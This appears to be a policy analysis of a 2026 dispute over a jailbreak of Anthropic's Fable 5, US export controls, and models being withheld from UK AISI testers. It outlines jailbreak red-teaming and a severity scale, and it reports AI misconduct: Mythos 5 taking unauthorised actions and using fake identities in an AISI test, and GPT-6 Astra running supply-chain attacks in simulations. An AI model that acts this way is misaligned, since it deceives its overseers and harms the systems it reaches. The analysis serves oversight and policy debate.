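Both sides agree that Amazon got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were supposed to block, but they disagree about how much an attacker would have gained from it.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for Amazon's researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

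Anthropic explains the apparent contradiction by pointing to the safety margin in its classifiers, which block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may therefore unlock only requests within this margin. Anthropic had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within it.

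Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that its findings came nowhere near justifying what the government did. Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a randomly chosen reviewer. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also judged that the abilities Amazon described were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, and CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts had made the same argument.

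Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026), but they haven't published evidence for this. They may have been thinking of future jailbreaks, since CyberScoop says the report convinced them that ones giving access to much more harmful abilities were close. That worry is reasonable, because researchers often demonstrate a weakness on easy targets before anyone tries hard ones.

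Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but it doesn't resolve this worry, because the same technique might also have worked on difficult ones. Testers could have checked by collecting vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, then using Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 for them. A high success rate would have supported the officials, and a rate near zero would have supported Anthropic. The company says the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it hasn't described a test like this one. CAISI and AISI both had the experience to run it.

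The government also complained about Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Officials described the controls as a last resort. Sacks also denied that the controls were related to the company's earlier quarrels with the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026).

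Much of the evidence on both sides comes from interested parties:

| Claim | Who makes it | Other public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found no universal jailbreak before launch | Anthropic | AISI had made progress towards one; no separate account from AISI or CAISI |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic | Outside security experts agree that the abilities were ordinary; no published repeat of the comparison |
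| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone | None |
| CAISI thinks the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic alone | No statement from CAISI |
| The bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | Unnamed officials | eWeek's report of an NSA check; nothing from the NSA itself |
| Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the order, but says officials gave it no details |

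The figure for the new classifier covers only the technique Amazon reported, and a new variant might get through more often. Even with that technique, if 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help in an attack, and it monitors users, so 100 attempts might well get an attacker banned. The stricter classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which hinders people trying to make software safer.

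According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the government to restrict the model. This would be stronger evidence if CAISI confirmed it. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI reached this view or how it tested the safeguards.

### Did the order override the testers?

No institute is on record as having found Fable 5 safe to release abroad, so "overridden" is the wrong word for what the Commerce Department's decision did to the institutes' evaluations. AISI and CAISI don't declare models safe. They found no universal jailbreak before launch, but that didn't rule out a narrow one, so their test results and Amazon's report can both be correct.

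AISI and CAISI had examined how hard it was to misuse Fable 5, but Lutnick's order was about who could use it. Under the order, an engineer in Ohio could legally have used the model with the weakness Amazon had found, while an engineer in Manchester could not. Consistent with this, Mythos 5 returned first although it has fewer safeguards, because the government trusted the organisations on its list. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure the government's own defences were ready, something officials could not learn from testing a model's safeguards.

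However, the reported reason for the order was a flaw in the safeguards, and finding such flaws is the institutes' job. Their evidence was therefore relevant, but nothing public shows that officials used it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to request the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked which agencies and outside evaluators had taken part and whether the department had held other companies' models to the same standard.

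In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and not on a phone call from Amazon, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was a job for CAISI, another part of the department. His reply indicates where such an evaluation would normally happen, but it doesn't establish that CAISI examined Amazon's report before the letter went out. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, which he said the law didn't require for this type of letter.

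It is therefore more accurate to say that the government acted without showing that it had consulted its testers than to say that it overrode them. If CAISI or NSA experts did advise Lutnick in private, "overridden" is even less accurate. But foreign governments couldn't have learned anything from that advice, and the pre-launch tests had almost no visible influence on the decision, far less than an unpublished report from a private company.

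### What a decision based on tests would have looked like

Government testers' findings can lead a developer to improve its safeguards, as they did in Anthropic's earlier work with the two institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the testers found blind spots in its filters and built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one.

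In June, officials could have sent Amazon's report to CAISI on the Thursday night. CAISI's staff already knew the model, so they could probably have reproduced a narrow bypass within hours and compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 over a few days. Officials should have sent the report to AISI too, since it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak and was well placed to judge whether Amazon's technique brought anyone closer to one. If the two institutes had disagreed, Lutnick would at least have known what they disagreed about.

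A serious jailbreak could do a great deal of harm in a few days, which justifies a temporary restriction while testers work, especially if the developer won't pause voluntarily. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or suspend access. Anthropic's refusal makes the government's impatience easier to understand, although 90 minutes is very little time to judge a threat that nobody has described.

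Even an emergency order can have a stated reason, an end date and a test for lifting it. Lutnick could have written that the restriction would end once CAISI confirmed that the technique no longer worked, or that it gave users nothing they couldn't get from Opus 4.8. The four members of Congress asked for such criteria. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

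If Anthropic's account is right, the reversal came closer to this than the order did, because CAISI tested both sets of safeguards before the controls ended. But Lutnick didn't mention any tests in his public explanation, so another developer couldn't tell from it what would satisfy him. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

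### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks with four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models can do the same | It speeds up even experts |
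| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | It takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In its fuller draft, Anthropic adds the four scores to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and the level is 0.

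Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

This makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can use another. It is less useful for judging how much danger people are in. Each time a company releases a more capable model, or a Chinese laboratory publishes one for download, the baseline rises and the same jailbreak scores lower, though it can do as much damage as before. A government worried about attacks on hospitals would want to know both how the jailbreak scores against the baseline and how much damage it can do.

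Anthropic and the officials disagreed about capability gain. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, Amazon's bypass would score zero, which would settle the matter. The scale would have helped them state their disagreement, but they would still have needed someone to run the test on harder vulnerabilities. The draft also doesn't say at what level a government should restrict a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises only to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

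AISI and CAISI could both apply the scale, since they already compare the hacking abilities of different models. There is no sign that a foreign institute helped write it. Anthropic thanks its industry partners and "the government", apparently the American one, for their feedback and invites comments from everyone else.

### Promises to one government

On 30 June Anthropic also made four commitments to the US government:

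- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government tests.
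- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation across the industry.

More time, more computing power and access to the safeguards themselves could greatly improve the testing, because they would address several weaknesses of short pre-launch tests. They would also make the American testers more dependent on Anthropic for equipment and advice, so it would be more important for the testers to also try attacks the company hadn't suggested.

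Anthropic offered all this under pressure. Bove notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another sudden shutdown would have worried investors. In July, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the officially voluntary path in the president's June executive order.

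The commitments don't mention any foreign institute or specify whether American agencies may share what they learn. Anthropic said it hoped its work with the US government might begin a template for global coordination, but in June it made its new promises of early access and shared warnings only to the United States.

### The view from abroad

The withdrawal affected allied countries immediately. Axios reported that it had weakened their cyber capabilities and left them uncertain about what would happen next. The approvals of 26 June went to American organisations, so foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer. On 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the US government about restoring their access to Mythos 5. AISI's testing before launch did not get British users an exemption, and there is no public evidence that the US government consulted the institute before cutting them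 off.

Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders around the world had become wary of relying on AI services that could disappear from the global market. He pointed to growing interest in sovereign AI, systems that a country controls itself. Keven Knight, the chief executive of the security firm Talion, thought that a longer restriction would have put Western organisations at a disadvantage while China's models advanced.

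The British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June, the day the controls ended. UK AISI's summary of the statement refers to making sure that developers build advanced AI safely and that the risks are well understood. The summary doesn't mention Fable 5, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Other foreign researchers had only documents to work with. In Norway, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the research institute Simula compared Anthropic's system card with four of the company's earlier ones and with others from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the centre aimed to judge how transparent and verifiable the reporting was and did not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can show that a claim lacks evidence, but not whether a safeguard works.

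Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that AISI could still test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted the model to selected American organisations. AISI would not get the same access to the model's successor, Mythos 5.1.

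## What happened to cooperation when models were withheld from British testers?

Cooperation between British testers and two American developers declined in September 2026 and recovered in October. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, and the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. By 12 October the British government had negotiated to restore access. Nobody publicly rejected an AISI finding during those weeks, but AISI apparently had no pre-release findings on at least two models.

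### From Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, to selected American organisations. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that it was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September.

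The British government reacted mildly at first. The Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Stan reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears among others in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

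On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

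Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the releases of 22 September and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had declined to submit in a month. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is less clear whether AISI also missed OpenAI's two models. All three models were on the market by the time the story appeared, and AISI could presumably use them as an ordinary customer. But it had lost the chance to test them before launch, when a developer can still fix a safeguard quietly, and probably also access to the versions without safeguards, which companies supply only by agreement.

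AISI kept publishing about models it already had, including GPT-6 Astra, which carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations of them (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Around the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on safety (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). So OpenAI was still willing to stop a launch while the White House's request stood, but there is no public sign that AISI contributed to the decision.

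The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, confirmed it the next day. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

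Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The disruption lasted at least five weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

### Washington's reasons

The senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. This is a good reason to delay a wide release. A model that can find flaws in hospital software will find them for anyone who uses it, so hospitals should fix the flaws before a wide release if they can.

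It is a weaker reason to keep a model from a testing institute, which doesn't pass it on to customers. AISI's agents had attacked real systems in July, and American officials might also have worried that a foreign government with early access would find flaws in widely used software before they did. But they could have addressed both concerns by setting conditions, such as requiring AISI to test on computers in the United States and report every new flaw immediately. There is no public sign that they offered this.

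The timing also casts doubt on the official's explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna almost three weeks after GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for cyber security and which AISI had already tested. Unless the newer models were better at hacking than Astra, keeping them from AISI would have done little to protect American systems.

The official's other reason was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies". This is a claim about who is entitled to go first, so no test result could refute it. It would also apply to Google, Microsoft and xAI, which had agreed to pre-release reviews by the US government, but Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the White House approached those two because they had launches coming.

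If American agencies test a model first, AISI may not have enough time to test it before launch. Suppose a developer has a model ready five weeks before launch. If American agencies take the 30 days that the June executive order allows, and AISI may start only when they finish, AISI has five days, but its quickest round of automated tests takes one to two weeks. If both governments started together, AISI would have the full five weeks and the Americans would lose only their head start.

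The request that developers delay AISI's access came from the office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was reportedly one of two White House officials helping to manage the American testing centre. He may have had sound security reasons for the request, but if that report is right, a foreign government would find it hard to treat the American centre's results as a neutral substitute for AISI's.

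### Had this always been the policy?

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to believe, because Anthropic said that both the US government and AISI had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch on 9 June. If the policy barred AISI from seeing models before release, Anthropic had openly ignored it three months earlier, yet the government didn't mention this in its public complaints about the company.

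The official may have meant only that American agencies had to finish testing a model before AISI began. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether that happened with Fable 5, because it doesn't give the order in which the two governments tested it. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra fits this reading only if American agencies had already finished with that model, and nobody has said publicly whether they had. But if companies had followed such a rule all along, the White House wouldn't have needed to ask them to follow it in September. It might have been reminding them of a rule they had become lax about, though then there would probably be some earlier evidence of the rule.

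*White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the administration had no plan in August to publish its review framework, so outsiders cannot look the policy up. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) relayed an Axios report that the process would cover only closed models, whose developers keep tight control of them. An American open-weight model would therefore not be reviewed, however capable it was, so "every new frontier model" was too broad even as a description of the government's own plans.

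The claim better describes how the government had treated customers. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers, and it let American organisations regain access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones. By September, serving Americans first was established practice for the most dangerous models. The public record suggests that applying this practice to AISI was new.

### Other explanations

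AISI's pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations was still in force at the time, which might explain part of what happened. Mythos 5.1 was built partly for cyber security, so Anthropic might have thought that AISI couldn't run the tests that mattered most.

But the pause can't explain why AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week that it missed Mythos 5.1. AISI could also have examined Mythos 5.1's safeguards or its knowledge of biology, an obvious subject for a model meant for life scientists. The pause does mean that Britain lost less, because an early look at Mythos 5.1 would have been worth less than usual while AISI's most demanding hacking tests were suspended.

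Anthropic's later conduct counts against the possibility that it also lost confidence in AISI after the incident, in which its Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In October the company published its own assessment of the model alongside AISI's report, and called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). If Anthropic had fallen out with AISI, it would probably have said more about the institute's mistakes and less about its own model's. However, its help in investigating an old model does not show that it was willing to hand over a new one.

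Another possibility is that Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back before anyone asked. The US government had forced two of its models offline in June, and the company had since promised American officials expanded early access, so it had good reason to avoid another dispute. Published accounts give the date of Politico's story but not of the request, so Anthropic may have been following an instruction nobody had yet reported or guessing what Washington wanted. In either case, fear of the US government would be a large part of the explanation.

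The evidence for American pressure is strongest for the late-September models, because officials from both governments confirmed the request. For Mythos 5.1 it is circumstantial but fairly good. Anthropic restricted the model to American organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access. That restriction wouldn't have automatically excluded AISI, which could still test Mythos 5 in June, when that model's customers were limited to approved American organisations. Somebody must have decided to treat Mythos 5.1 differently, but we don't know who.

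### An ignored finding and a missing test

A foreign evaluation may have no effect because a government or developer disregards its findings, or because the test never takes place. The June dispute over Fable 5 was closer to the first case, since testers had examined the model but nothing public shows that officials used their results. In the September episode, the test never took place.

Others can still act on a finding that a developer disregards. Suppose AISI reports a universal jailbreak and the developer launches the model anyway. AISI can say publicly that it warned the company, other testers can repeat the attack, and a parliamentary committee can ask the minister what he did about it. The developer may turn out to be right, but both sides have made claims that others can check.

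If AISI never receives the model, it can't say that the safeguards are weak, and the developer has no British result to answer. Both can truthfully say that they don't disagree about the model. A later disaster wouldn't show that testing by AISI would have prevented it, because AISI might have missed the flaw too.

In the example of 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, suppose that one institute is American, the other is AISI, and their misses partly overlap. Each would flag 24 flawed models that the other had passed, so officials would have 48 disagreements to look into. If the United States withheld all the models from AISI, there would be no disagreements, but 60 flawed models would get through with only clean reports, instead of 36. Anyone who judged the system by how rarely institutes disagreed would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

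Testers who know that a government or company can cut off their access might also soften their reports on the models they do test, even if nobody tells them to. AISI's harsh results on GPT-6 Astra, published while the American request was in force, suggest that it hadn't become timid. But readers can't see what AISI might have removed from its reports before publishing them.

AISI could partly remedy this with little work by keeping a public register of major releases. Each entry would state whether the developer had offered AISI the model, which version it offered, and how many days before launch. Once a model is out, these facts would rarely help an attacker. Developers might dislike the register, and some might share less in response, but people would at least learn of a missing test from AISI rather than from newspapers, as they did in September.

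### What governments did next

Britain has regained access, and AISI was testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra within a month of Narayan's announcement. But the two governments don't seem to have published any terms, and if Washington changes its mind again, access could end as quickly as it was restored.

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

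The Paris Call would probably have made no difference in September. Both companies that received the White House's request have signed it, but the US government hasn't, and a company could say that testing by a foreign institute wasn't "appropriate" while its own government objected. Google hasn't signed either, but that is less of a concern for AISI because the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. The shared alerts may be the more useful promise, because an alert about a dangerous model could reach governments that never got to test it.

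Britain has a more ambitious plan. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A G20 agreement would cover the United States and China, the governments that matter most, which are both missing from the Paris Call. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker wording.

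The heading "independent checks" does not settle the hardest question, which is who may do the testing. An American government could accept independent testing of every frontier model and still insist that the testers be American. AISI would benefit most from a promise in the compact that no government will ask a developer to withhold a model from another member's testers without giving a written reason and an end date. The US government might accept that more readily than a right of access, since it could still delay a test when it had a real security concern.

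Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI become less dependent on early access to models. It could set requirements that the national accreditation service would use to certify British companies that test AI. It could also research ways to verify what AI developers are doing, and to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They argue that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower. Spending less effort on pre-release evaluations would also free up staff.

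This work wouldn't replace the missing tests, though much of it would be worth doing even if AISI's access were secure. A certified British company would need the same unreleased models from the same developers, and the White House could ask those developers to withhold them from a private tester, as it did with AISI. Research on verification might help more in the long run, if it produced a way to check claims about a model without having the model.

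### Options for countries without frontier developers

Britain had some access to models before they were withheld, while other governments were still trying to get it. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) reports that European governments were seeking models like Mythos in the spring for their own security tests. A country in this position has four main options, which work differently for a model that anyone can buy than for one that only American organisations can use.

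| Option | Leverage over a model on public sale, such as Opus 5.5 | Leverage over a model restricted to Americans, such as Mythos 5.1 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Good against an American request, poor against an American order | The same, if the developer does other business in the country | Less openness, and perhaps later launches |
| Conditions on market entry | Depends on the size of the market | None, unless the conditions cover the developer's other models | Going without useful models |
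| Testing after release | None over the launch, some over later repairs | None | The public is exposed while tests run |
| Pooled testing | More than any member has alone | Some, if the members act together | Slower talks, more secrets to guard, shared mistakes |

A legal right of access would have been most useful in September, when the White House "asked" companies to hold models back, according to Koopman (2026) in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, although headlines, including that one, described an instruction. A company that receives a request from one government and has a legal duty to another can reasonably say that it must obey the law. The duty would be much less useful against an export control order like the one in June, because the company would have to break one country's law, probably that of the country where it has fewer staff and less money at stake.

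A legal right of access might make companies less open with testers, so a sensible statute would leave the existing agreements in place and apply only when a developer refused access.

A government can ban the sale of a model in its territory until its institute has tested it, without requiring an American company to send anything abroad. The EU can make this threat credibly because few companies would give up customers in 27 countries. Britain's threat would be weaker and Kenya's weaker still. A company might respond by launching there a few months late, after everyone else has found the worst problems, which could be good or bad depending on how much local people needed the model.

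British officials might need frontier models for defence. Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in British government systems. If Britain banned the best models while it argued about access, its officials would find fewer such weaknesses, but foreign attackers could still use the models. A narrower condition would be less disruptive. The government could refuse to buy untested models for its own departments and leave everyone else free to use them. Public contracts are a small part of the market, but companies value them partly because other customers notice what governments buy.

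Setting conditions on a model's sale gives Britain no leverage if the model isn't for sale. Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 to ordinary British customers, so a British ban on selling it would have put no pressure on the company. Parliament could go further and ban all of a developer's models until AISI had seen the most capable one. That would give Britain leverage, but it would also hurt thousands of businesses over a decision that may have been made in Washington, and ministers would struggle to sustain it.

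An institute can test a public model after release without special permission, and without the developer's cooperation if the weights are public. This testing can't delay the launch, but the results can show hospitals what to patch, give the developer a reason to repair a safeguard, and inform decisions about the next model. Its value depends on speed, because criminals can look for the same jailbreaks during the weeks an institute spends finding them.

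An institute testing as an ordinary customer also sees less than one with an agreement, and the developer may ban its account if monitoring detects dangerous questions. British testers couldn't have tested Mythos 5.1 this way because they couldn't become customers. So the two options that depend least on American goodwill don't work for the restricted models, which are likely to be the most dangerous.

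Pooled testing could give smaller countries more leverage. Several governments would pay for one team, or agree on a common request, so that a developer dealt with them once instead of ten times. The international network's members outside the United States have roughly 800 million people, more than twice the American population. If they all promised to delay buying any model withheld from their joint team, its developer would have a commercial reason to press the US government for permission to give the team access.

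Such a promise would be hard to keep. Each member would be tempted to make its own deal, as Britain did in October. Britain also has the most to lose from a pool, because its own access is better than what the others could expect. Sharing would let more people handle unreleased models and working exploits, which would make American officials more nervous. One team's mistakes would also affect every member.

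Joining a pool is probably the only way for a country the size of Kenya to have any influence before a launch. It could also set up a small local team to test released models in its own languages, which wouldn't need anyone's permission. Britain has more choices. A right of access held in reserve would protect AISI against another informal request, and a purchasing rule would give companies a reason to respect that right. Neither would overcome an American export order. To do that, Britain would need other countries willing to go without the same model at the same time.
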